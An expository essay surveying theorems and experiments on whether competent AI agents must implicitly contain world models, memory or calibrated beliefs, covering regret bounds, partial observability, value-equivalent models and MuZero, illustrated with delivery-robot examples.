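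An imperfect robot can switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. If the robot rolled forward at *k* = 2, it would succeed with probability 0.38 instead of 0.62, a regret of 38 per cent. Turning left at *k* = 3 would give a regret of 46 per cent. A robot whose regret is always below 38 per cent therefore switches at the same *k* as an optimal robot. If the limit were 50 per cent, the robot could begin rolling forward at *k* = 2, 3 or 4.

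### How accurate the recovered model is

Let $N$ be the number of attempts, $p$ the true probability, $X$ the number of slips and $k^*$ the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. Just before the switch, the agent bet on at least $k^*$ slips, and at the switch it bet on at most $k^*$. Since its regret is at most $\delta$, each of these events must have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. A version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits how far $k^*$ can be from the average number of slips, $Np$:

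$$|k^* - Np| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{Np(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

Dividing by $N$ turns this into a limit on the error of the estimate $k^*/N$. Because $N$ attempts need a goal depth of $n = 2N + 1$, the bound in terms of depth is

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 51, or 25 attempts, the error is at most about 0.105 if the true probability is 0.5. If the true probability is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.021. This bound is smaller but about twice the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all. Even an optimal agent, given 25 attempts, will bet on no slips whenever the probability of a slip is below about 2.7 per cent, so the observer can't tell a ramp that is slippery one time in 40 from one that never is.

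Accurately estimating the probability of a rare event requires much longer goals. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees an error of at most a tenth of the true probability at a goal depth of about 220 if that probability is 0.5, and about 22,000 if it is 0.01. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extract a world model to check whether an agent's plans are safe, since most serious accidents are rare.

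On the other hand, the bound doesn't require the agent to be especially good. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy on every goal with up to 2,001 sub-goals, every transition probability recovered from its choices will still be within 0.05 of the true value.

### Agents with one-step goals

An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need a world model in this sense. If a robot at a junction has to be in the kitchen one step later, it needs to know only which action is most likely to take it there. It should turn left whether left works 90 per cent of the time and right 80 per cent, or left works 2 per cent of the time and right 1 per cent.

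Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on every one-step goal put no limit on any single transition probability. Any such choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have identical effects, and there that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The choices still show which action is at least as good as the others, but one-step goals only compare unknown probabilities with each other. The ramp goal instead compares an unknown probability with a threshold that the observer controls.

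### Why the recovered model is true

Savage's theorem also recovers something like beliefs from choices, but these are whatever beliefs would make the choices consistent, and they may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random, though an agent can act at random without learning anything about the world.

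Suppose the robot is convinced that it slips on the ramp only one time in 20. It rolls forward at *k* = 0, because it puts the probability of ten attempts without a slip at 0.60. Under Savage's approach, we would attribute this belief to the robot and find nothing wrong with it. But the robot actually succeeds 3 per cent of the time, and turning left would have raised that to 97 per cent. Its regret is 97 per cent, so it is not a competent agent by the theorem's definition.

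The recovered model is true because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. No agent can be competent at all of these goals and badly wrong about the ramp, but the theorem doesn't show that training produces agents that are competent at them. The same query can also recover the agent's own world model, true or false, with the same error bound, if the observer assumes that the agent is nearly optimal *according to that model*. This is closer to what Savage's procedure does, but the assumption is weaker than Savage's, which requires consistent preferences over all the available actions.

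### A test on small agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the query in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most 5 different next states. They gave each agent a record of between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from the record and used its estimates to plan. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agent's choices, on goals of various depths. The mean errors below are averages over ten agents for each length of record:

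| Steps in the record | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of the agents met the competence assumption, because they failed completely on some goals at every depth and length of record. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not apply to them. The extraction algorithm still produced better models from agents that had more experience and could handle longer goals. Beyond a depth of about 200, the errors hardly changed, presumably because the algorithm had already recovered the agent's own estimates and the remaining error was in those estimates.

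The errors are less impressive than they look, because guessing zero for every transition would give a mean error of only 0.05. For each state and action, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. The models recovered from the least experienced agents had errors much larger than 0.05, and the best model's error was about 40 per cent below it.

These agents were also built with explicit world models. The experiment shows that the query can recover a model from the choices of an agent that plans with one, even if the agent plans badly for some goals. A harder test would use an agent that learned from rewards alone, because its choices on related goals might be too inconsistent to determine a single probability.

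### How broad the competence must be

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the theorem's goals feel unnatural and that achieving them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. The objection has some force. People don't ask delivery robots to slip on a ramp more than three times in ten, and a robot that can tell for every *k* whether it will probably slip more than *k* times unsurprisingly knows how slippery the ramp is. The more interesting claim is that agents with more ordinary abilities also know this. Richens and colleagues think it likely that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough to recover a world model.

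The original goal for ten attempts contains 1,024 alternative sequences, one for every possible order of slips and clean runs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces this to two sequences per goal, such as slipping once or making three clean runs in a row. If the probability of a slip is 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three clean runs (0.34) to one slip (0.30), but prefers one slip to four clean runs (0.24). Those two choices place the probability between about 0.28 and 0.32. As the goal depth $n$ grows, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the original bound. The proof also covers imperfect agents whose regret is below one half.

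The agent must still be good at all of these goals for every transition in the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that decides from the current state and goal alone can't keep its regret below any fixed level at every goal depth. Intuitively, this is because small shortfalls compound. If a robot gets through a doorway 95 per cent as often as the best policy, it gets through 50 such doorways in a row only 8 per cent as often. The original theorem still holds at any given depth. But for these agents, ever longer goals can't make up for high regret and guarantee an ever more accurate model, because regret doesn't stay below a fixed level as the goals get longer.

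Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting the checkout form, and can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never uses. Their query asks the agent to choose between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 occurrences of a transition, and needs low regret only on goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. With $N$ attempts, the error is at most

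$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For 25 attempts, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, this is about 0.055, roughly half the original bound. But the second term doesn't shrink with more attempts, so the original bound is tighter for very long goals. To certify a transition, the algorithm checks its result against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

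*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to *afforded* actions, meaning actions that reliably have their intended result in the current state. For example, picking up a block is afforded if nothing is on top of it. The paper also allows the agent to exceed its regret limit on some goals. The observer then chooses the switching point that disagrees with the fewest of the agent's moves, so a few mistakes have little effect. Suppose the observer uses 100 attempts, and the agent has a 5 per cent chance on each goal of falling more than 0.1 short of the best success probability. Under the paper's bound, there is then a less than 3 per cent chance that the recovered probability is off by more than about 0.105.

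This calculation relies on the agent's mistakes being independent, which is unlikely if they come from a false belief. The robot that thinks it slips only one time in 20 makes the wrong first move at *k* = 0, 1 and 2, so wrong moves outnumber right ones where the switch should be.

Khetarpal and colleagues also show why an agent might be better off with a partial model. In a simulated task with three blocks, they used a language model to predict the results of actions during a search for a plan. When the search considered every action, it found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When it considered only actions that the language model judged possible, using rules from the researchers' prompt, it needed an average of 2.75 simulations to find one. The test illustrates that a capable planner can leave out much of the world, though it doesn't involve recovering a model from an agent's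 choices.

### What a single goal reveals

An agent with only one goal needs to know far less. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function and chooses its action from the current state alone. Their $n$ is the number of states rather than the goal depth, and $m$ is the number of actions, so there are $m^n$ such policies. The observer initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

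In almost every environment, exactly one policy is optimal. Swapping the labels of actions turns environments where one policy is optimal into environments where another is, so each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. This holds for any non-constant reward function that depends only on the state.

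For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition parameters, so the observer gets about a fortieth of a bit per parameter. The policy shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much or why. Placing every parameter in one of eight equally likely ranges would take roughly 5,700 bits, or optimal policies for more than 120 different reward functions.

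These figures assume that the observer has no prior information distinguishing one action from another, and they apply only to perfect policies without memory or randomness. They still suggest how much the original theorem depends on its variety of goals, since a perfect policy for a single task can contain almost no information about the environment's transition function.

### When the environment changes

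All of these results keep the environment fixed, but Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the goal fixed and change the environment. They prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which describes what affects what and how strongly. The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches from one decision to another.

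The robot in the earlier example chooses between a shortcut across a floor and a long way round. With the long way worth 4 points, it should take the shortcut only if the probability of a wet floor is below 0.3. Suppose a sprinkler by the entrance wets the floor with probability 0.8 when it is on. The robot can't see the floor, but someone tells it that they have either switched on the sprinkler, with probability *q*, or dried the floor by hand. The floor is then wet with probability 0.8*q*, so an optimal robot switches to the long way at *q* = 0.375. An observer who sees this can calculate 0.3/0.375 = 0.8, the probability that the sprinkler wets the floor when it is on. If the sprinkler and the wet floor were only correlated, turning the sprinkler on by hand would leave the floor as likely to be wet as usual, and the robot would switch at a different *q*.

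Richens and Everitt show how to recover the full causal model of everything that affects an optimal agent's utility, in almost all tasks of this kind. If the agent has a small amount of regret, the recovered model has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

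Coping with changes like these takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that if two features of the environment, such as the sprinkler and the wetness of the floor, change within the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one affects the other. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing this, as long as nobody interferes with the sprinkler.

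The causal theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't influence the part of the environment that affects its reward. It covers classifying images or choosing a route across a floor that may already be wet, but not most of what robots and software agents do, because their actions change the situation in which they act next. The proof also assumes that the agent has a good policy for each change to the environment. In the simplest case, the agent has such a policy because someone has told it what changed, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent could work out what changed from its own observations.

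### What the query leaves open

An agent can be competent without predicting anything. For example, an enormous table that listed the right first move for every goal would pass the switching query. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is correct if it means that a general agent's policy must contain the information in a world model. That doesn't mean developers have to build a model into the agent or train one separately, because ordinary training on rewards might supply the same information.

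They also argue that a general agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy depends on the activations. But while the agent is working on one goal, its activations need to carry only the right move for that goal, such as turning left. The observer gets the number 0.3 by combining the agent's answers to many goals, and that number might never appear in the activations during any single run. The weights must contain the information in some form, but a probe for the probability of slipping could still find nothing.

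Conversely, an agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that it fails many of the goals, so its choices may not reveal what it knows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case a probe might succeed where their own method fails.

The query does not show whether the agent updates its model in response to evidence. The observer looks only at the agent's first move, when the agent has seen only its starting state, so the recovered model reflects what the agent already knew. If the agent knows the correct probability and that probability never changes, a few more slips should not alter its estimate. But if someone resurfaced the ramp so that the robot almost never slipped, and the robot kept acting as if it would slip three times in ten, it would no longer be competent in the changed environment, and the theorem does not imply that it would notice.

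### Random choices and hidden states

Agents often need to update because they can't see the state of their environment. Cifuentes extends the theorem to this case, but first allows the agent to choose at random, which can help when information is missing. For example, a robot might have to turn left in one room and right in another to reach the exit, though the rooms look identical. A robot without memory that always makes the same move will get stuck in one of them, but one that picks its moves at random will get out eventually.

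For agents that choose at random, the proof requires regret below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move in the ramp problem would always succeed at least half as often as the best policy without knowing anything about the ramp. If the limit on regret is 10 per cent, the robot has to turn left at least 74 per cent of the time at *k* = 2 and roll forward at least 78 per cent of the time at *k* = 3. An observer who knows how often the robot makes each move can therefore still find the switch, but the guarantee is weaker. For 25 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, the error can be up to about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that never chooses at random.

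Now suppose every state looks the same to the robot, so it never knows where it is. After its first move, it can do no better than wander at random. Eventually it will have rolled forward on the ramp ten times and either achieved its goal or failed, without being able to tell which. Its first move affects its chances as before, so it still has to know how slippery the ramp is. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies holds even in this extreme case.

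This robot has an accurate model of how its environment works but no useful estimate of the environment's current state, and its observations give it no evidence to track. The result depends on the goals referring to true states. If they referred to what the robot observes, a robot to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random might no longer be the best policy. Proving that an agent must keep track of its situation requires tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent has already observed. Nayebi's theorems use such tasks.

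## What an agent must remember when it cannot see everything

The classical theory of partly observed environments shows that a belief state is enough for choosing the best action, but not that an agent needs one. The theory goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) and Edward Sondik's 1971 doctoral thesis, and Kaelbling and colleagues later brought it to AI researchers. Nayebi asks what any successful agent, not just an optimal one, must remember.

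### Sufficient and necessary belief states

The growl counter in the tiger problem shows that an agent can do without a full probability distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues call this kind of device a *plan graph*. The agent remembers only its current place in the graph, takes the action written there, and follows the arrow for whatever it observes next. In some other problems, no finite graph is enough. Even with only two hidden states, an optimal agent may have to keep a count that can grow without limit.

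Exact planning with belief states also takes a lot of computation. As Chattopadhayay and Halder note, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. A trained network that does well in a complicated environment is therefore probably using shortcuts, and its success alone doesn't show that it computes a belief state.

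If other agents are present, a belief about the world may not be enough. Suppose two robots approach the same narrow doorway. To predict whether the second will wait, the first has to estimate what the second has seen, including what it has seen of the first, and so on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that an agent in such settings needs beliefs about the other agents' histories as well as the state, and that in general no finite summary of the past is enough. This difficulty doesn't arise in Nayebi's theorems, which are about a single agent.

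### Turning predictions into bets

Nayebi builds the theorems from *tests* of the form "if I do this, will I see that?" A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a list of the observations that would count as a yes. Suppose the second and third floors of a building have identical corridors, and the robot's charger is usually at the end of the second-floor corridor. One test is "If I roll to the end of the corridor, will I see the charger?"

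Each test becomes a bet on yes or no. The robot reports its answer, which has no effect on its surroundings, and then carries out the prescribed actions. It succeeds if its report was right. Given everything that has happened so far, each test has a correct probability of a yes, and the list of these probabilities is the *predictive state*. It serves the same purpose as a belief state but refers only to actions and observations. If two hidden states would always lead to the same observations, the predictive state doesn't distinguish them. Cifuentes, by contrast, needed goals that referred to the hidden states.

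Suppose the correct probability of seeing the charger is 0.8. Betting yes succeeds 80 per cent of the time and betting no 20 per cent, so a wrong bet gives up 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent, of the best possible success rate. A robot that bets wrongly one time in ten on this test has a regret of 7.5 per cent. In general, let $w$ be the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet, and let $m$ be the distance between the correct probability and one half. The regret on that test is then

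$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

The fraction is the cost of a wrong bet. It is 0.18 if the likelier answer has a probability of 0.55, 0.67 if it has a probability of 0.75, and 0.89 if it has a probability of 0.9. If $m$ is at least $\gamma$, a wrong bet costs at least

$$c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

An agent with low average regret therefore can't often be wrong when the answer is fairly clear. If its average regret is 5 per cent, and one answer has a probability of at least 0.75 in half of all cases, it bets wrongly in at most 0.05/(0.5 × 0.667), or 15 per cent, of those cases. We can infer little from its regret about how it bets when the odds are nearly even.

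The result would be empty if the right answer were nearly always yes. Like the regulator that fixes the putter at 63 degrees, an agent that always said yes would then do well without predicting anything. Nayebi excludes this case by requiring that clear yeses and clear noes both come up reasonably often.

### The cost of merging two histories

Suppose a sign beside the lift gives the floor number, and the robot has since rolled past it. The probability of finding the charger at the end of the corridor is 0.75 on the second floor and 0.25 on the third. The robot's current view is the same on both floors. If its memory is also the same, it has to bet the same way on both. If it always bets yes, its regret is zero on the second floor and 67 per cent on the third, for an average of 33 per cent. Always betting no, or tossing a coin, gives the same average.

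Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this example. Someone draws a pair of histories that end in the same observation, and a test. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent has the same memory after both histories *and* that the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{c(\gamma)}{2}$$

The factor of one half appears because the agent makes the same bet with the same probability after both histories, so its two chances of being wrong add up to 1. When $\gamma = 0.25$, $c(\gamma)$ is 0.667, so if $q$ is 0.3, the average regret is at least 0.1 however the agent bets. Conversely, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can have a $q$ of at most 0.06.

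Nayebi's theorem covers evidence the agent receives along the way, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues covered only what an agent knew at the start. The two histories in Nayebi's theorem end in the same observation, so any difference in memory must come from what happened earlier. The sign must have changed the robot in some way, and that change must last until the robot makes its bet.

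The theorem also applies when the rules of the environment can change. Suppose the robot slips on 30% of its crossings of a ramp, but on only 2% after someone resurfaces the ramp. The probability of at least one slip in the next five crossings falls from 0.83 to 0.10. Once the robot has crossed enough times to make the difference clear, it should bet confidently on a slip in the first case and against one in the second, so a robot with low regret must have a different memory in the two cases. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to emotions, which also affect behaviour across many tasks, but a simple tally of recent slips would be enough here.

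The memory can take any form that keeps the necessary distinctions. Nayebi proves that two agents' memories can be translated exactly into each other if both agents' average regret on the same tests goes to zero and neither stores unnecessary distinctions. The second condition resembles Wentworth's requirement of minimal memory, which trained networks need not meet. A language model that keeps a full transcript satisfies the memory theorem without condensing the transcript into an estimate.

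### What even-odds bets leave open

An agent could bet perfectly on every such test and still have badly calibrated probabilities. Nayebi shows this with an environment with four hidden states. In an equivalent example, a robot waits outside a closed room that is either lit or dark. Whatever the robot does next, the door opens, and from then on it sees a room that is always lit or always dark. The room is lit with probability 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another.

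Every test in this environment depends only on whether "lit throughout" and "dark throughout" count as a yes. The answer is certainly yes if both count and certainly no if neither does. If only one counts, the robot should bet that the room is lit throughout, because that is the likelier outcome in both buildings. The best bets are the same in both buildings, so nobody could tell from a perfect agent's bets which building it was in.

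Bets at even odds reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, so an agent that treated a 60 per cent chance as a 90 per cent chance would have no regret on them. Many decisions, such as when to stop listening in the tiger problem, require a more precise probability.

### Graded bets and calibration

Nayebi addresses this by varying the odds. The agent now chooses between betting that the test will come out yes and entering a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of success. It should choose the lottery if $\lambda$ is higher than the probability of a yes. With ten lotteries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an agent that correctly puts the probability at 0.7 prefers the bet to the first seven, so an observer who counts these choices can estimate the probability as 7/10.

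In general, with $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\delta$, the recovered probability $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\text{average of } (\hat p - p)^2 \;\le\; 2\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

The second term comes from the gaps between the lotteries. With a single lottery at one half, it is 0.25, so the probability recovered from even a perfect agent could be off by 0.5. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1 per cent, the bound is 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 0.15. 100 lotteries would reduce this only to about 0.14, because nearly all of the bound now comes from the agent's regret.

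An error of 0.15 may seem large for an agent that gives up only 1 per cent of the achievable success rate. The reason is that an agent with a slightly wrong probability makes mistakes only when the two options are almost equally good. The following table applies the ten lotteries to an event whose true probability is 0.7:

| Probability the agent acts on | Lotteries it wrongly turns down | Average regret |
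|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.75, 0.85 | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 5.1% |

With many lotteries, an agent's probability of success falls by half the square of the error in its probability estimate. An error of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.005, and being certain of something that happens only 70 per cent of the time lowers it by about 0.05. Graded bets therefore favour correct probabilities, but only weakly when the agent's estimate is already close. Good performance is thus much better evidence that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones than that it is well calibrated.

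Ordinary tasks can provide graded bets if their stakes vary, as they did for the robot when the value of taking the longer route changed from day to day.

Graded bets also help test whether an agent *updates* correctly. Suppose the charger is behind the door with probability 0.5 before the robot sees a sign, and 0.75 afterwards. If the robot's bets are about right both times, the sign must have shifted them by about the right amount, whether or not anything inside the robot resembles Bayes' rule. But the bound covers an average over histories, so it guarantees a roughly correct update only if both situations come up often enough in the evaluation.

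Under stronger assumptions, an observer can recover the update rule. The observer adds compound tests, such as "Will I see a potted plant at the corner, and then the charger?" If the plant has probability 0.5 and the plant followed by the charger has probability 0.4, then after seeing the plant the robot should give the charger a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Nayebi's proof assumes that a finite set of tests is enough to predict all the others by a linear formula, and that the observer can query the agent after enough different histories. Nayebi suggests that this might be realistic for agents that carry out limited, repeatable workflows.

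### Agents that can start again

Querying an agent many times after the same history is difficult because each query adds to the history. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume an observer can reset the agent and its environment to the start of an episode. The observer can then recreate a history and ask a different question each time. They show that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly contain a model that predicts its observations.

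Recreating a history exactly can take an enormous number of episodes. If each of 20 observations has two equally likely outcomes, a particular sequence occurs about once in a million episodes. Goyal and Yadav show that the observer can instead accept any history that leads to nearly the same belief state. This adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of episodes needed.

Resets are easy for a software agent working on a copy of a computer system, but much harder for a robot in a busy building. Their result also requires the agent to be optimal, while Nayebi's allows some regret.

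### Ordinary goals in place of bets

All of Nayebi's tasks are predictions, so one could object that the theorems only show that an agent must predict well to be good at predicting. Nayebi replies that any agent can commit internally to one of two incompatible plans before it acts, so the explicit report makes no real difference. This is fair for some tasks. If the robot urgently needs to charge and can search only one corridor, turning left is a bet on where the charger is. But many tasks contain no such choice, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such tasks are.

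In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) get a similar result from ordinary goals. Their agent sees its position but not which of several versions of the environment it is in. Suppose the agent is a robot that can't see which floor it is on, and every good route passes through a junction where it must turn left on the second floor and right on the third. A wrong turn loses it one point. If the robot's average score on each floor is within 0.1 of the best possible, it can take the wrong turn at most 10 per cent of the time. Since its memory determines how it turns, somebody who saw only its memory at the junction could name the floor correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

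This conclusion does not follow if one action is good in both versions. If the lift is to the left on both floors, a robot heading for the lift can forget which floor it is on. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this precise by comparing an agent that remembers everything with one that sees the true state. The first agent does as well as the second if and only if some single action is best in every state that its history leaves possible. Otherwise it does worse, and better memory would not help.

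Yamin and colleagues tested their theorem in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and the other down. The agent knows which end to reach, but in half of the conditions the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. One step into either arm reveals whether they are swapped. After training, agents with memory reached the right end 75 to 88 per cent of the time. An agent without memory did so 19 per cent of the time, though it could have reached 50 per cent by picking an arm and sticking to it. It often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor, apparently because training had pushed it towards opposite actions in the same place.

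The researchers also trained a probe to predict from each agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the probe did no better than chance, because the corridor contains no evidence about the controls. After the agents returned from an arm, the probe was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for those with memory, but still at chance for the one without. In this small case, information about the controls appeared in the activations of the agents with memory only after they had encountered the evidence.

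The agreement with the theorem is looser than it seems. The theorem assumes that the agent does almost as well as one that already knows whether the controls are swapped. No agent can do that in ForkWorld, since nothing reveals whether they are swapped before the first choice at the fork. Nayebi's definition of regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent's bet with the best bet possible given the same history.

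### What low average regret can hide

Nayebi requires low regret only on average, whereas Richens and colleagues required it on every goal. Averaging is closer to how people evaluate real systems, but an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about any particular transition. Nayebi also applies the betting argument to fully observed environments, using the queries about how many times the robot will slip. In an environment with 20 states, the transition probabilities average 0.05. If the goals are long, an agent that always bets on "at most *k*", whatever the transition, is wrong for only about one value of *k* in 20, so its average regret is about 5 per cent.

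The requirement that clear yeses and clear noes both come up reasonably often prevents this in the partly observed case, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps distinctions that rarely matter. Suppose a faint smell of burning means that a corridor is unsafe, and the smell matters in one test out of 1,000. A robot that never registers the smell, and bets perfectly otherwise, has an average regret of at most 0.1 per cent. If the smell matters in none of the tests, ignoring it adds no regret. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its goals never test.

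## Errors that reward does not correct

Training for reward leaves in place any mistake that doesn't lower reward. A mistake can leave reward unchanged because no outcome the agent is trained to seek depends on it, or because a second mistake cancels it out.

### Models that are right only about value

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. An agent that plans with a model uses it to calculate values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the model has to be right only about those calculations. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, one step of the calculation is

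$$T_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

This is the average immediate reward plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state, $S'$. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this step gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave its parcel in either of two lobbies. To get there it has to cross a crowded hall, and the crowd may push it off course:

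| Where the robot ends up | Value | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East lobby | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| West lobby | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loading bay | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stuck in the hall | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Average value** | | **7** | **7** | **7** |

Model A swaps the probabilities of the two lobbies. Model B rules out the loading bay, although the robot ends up there one time in five, and offsets this error in its other probabilities. A robot that plans with either model will cross the hall whenever the alternative is worth less than 7, as it would with the true probabilities.

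New goals can expose these errors. If the parcel has to go to the west lobby, the east lobby is worth 0 instead of 10. Crossing the hall is then worth 2 points on average, but Model A gives 6. Model B still gives 2, so this goal doesn't expose its error. If the robot instead has to collect something from the loading bay, only the loading bay is worth 10. The true average is again 2, but Model B gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the right average for all three goals.

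Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can shrink but never enlarge the set of value-equivalent models, until only the true model is left. A function adds nothing if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set, so the variety of functions matters more than their number. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, for example, has 1,900 free transition parameters. Even if the agent considers every action, ten independent value functions can leave up to 1,000 degrees of freedom in the model, while 20 leave none.

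Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a small model can't be right about everything. They compared models trained to get values right with models of the same capacity trained to predict the next state. In two grid environments and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the models trained on values generally led to better policies, and the difference was especially large when the models were most restricted. So when capacity is limited, a model that is less accurate overall can produce a policy that earns more reward.

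### MuZero's model

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without a simulator of the rules to plan with. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, called the internal state. A second takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third estimates the value of an internal state and suggests moves. MuZero uses these estimates and suggestions to guide a search through simulated sequences of moves.

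During training, MuZero runs its model on the moves it made and compares the results with the real rewards, later estimates of value, and the moves its search preferred. Nothing compares the simulated states with what the board or screen showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition model "has no explicit target". The model could therefore be wrong about most of the screen and still predict the score.

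He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model predicts the score. They trained 80 agents on the pole-balancing task, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of moves with the actual rewards. For the agents' own policies, the predictions were very accurate over short sequences but became steadily worse over longer ones, even within the five or ten steps used in training. Errors were larger for sequences that an agent was less likely to make. In pole-balancing and the moon landing, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

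He and colleagues tested how much the model could contribute by itself by removing the network's suggested moves, so that the search explored freely, and replacing its value estimates with simulated play. In pole-balancing, the search still worked to some extent, though much worse than with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in the other two environments. The suggested moves had apparently kept the search on paths where the model was fairly accurate. He and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found that MuZero's simulated transitions diverged from real ones, and that planning after training improved little on the policy network alone in most domains.

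Many of these errors concern the rewards themselves, so not all of them are harmless like the lobby-swapping kind. They can persist because MuZero seldom makes the moves that would expose them, and its search seldom relies on them. The agents in these tests were trained on small, deterministic tasks, so we can't infer from the results how accurate MuZero's model of Go is. Variants of MuZero that are also trained to predict observations, or to keep simulated and real states consistent, may have more accurate models.

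### Wrong beliefs and unusual goals

An unusual goal can hide a false belief, just as one error about spills hid another in the earlier route-planning example. Suppose two robots carry glassware and can take a shortcut across a floor where they might fall. One gives a fall a probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 100 points. The other gives it a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 20 points. Both expect to lose 10 points to falls by crossing, so both cross only if the shortcut gains them more than 10 points. Somebody who watched them make this choice a thousand times could not tell whether the second robot had a false belief about the floor or cared unusually little about broken glass.

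This works for any belief. Let $p(s)$ be the correct probability of state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ the utility of action $a$ in that state. For any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive wherever $p(s)$ is,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

An agent that believes $q$ and has the utilities in the square brackets therefore ranks all its actions correctly. In the example, the ratio is 0.1/0.5, so a loss of 100 becomes a loss of 20.

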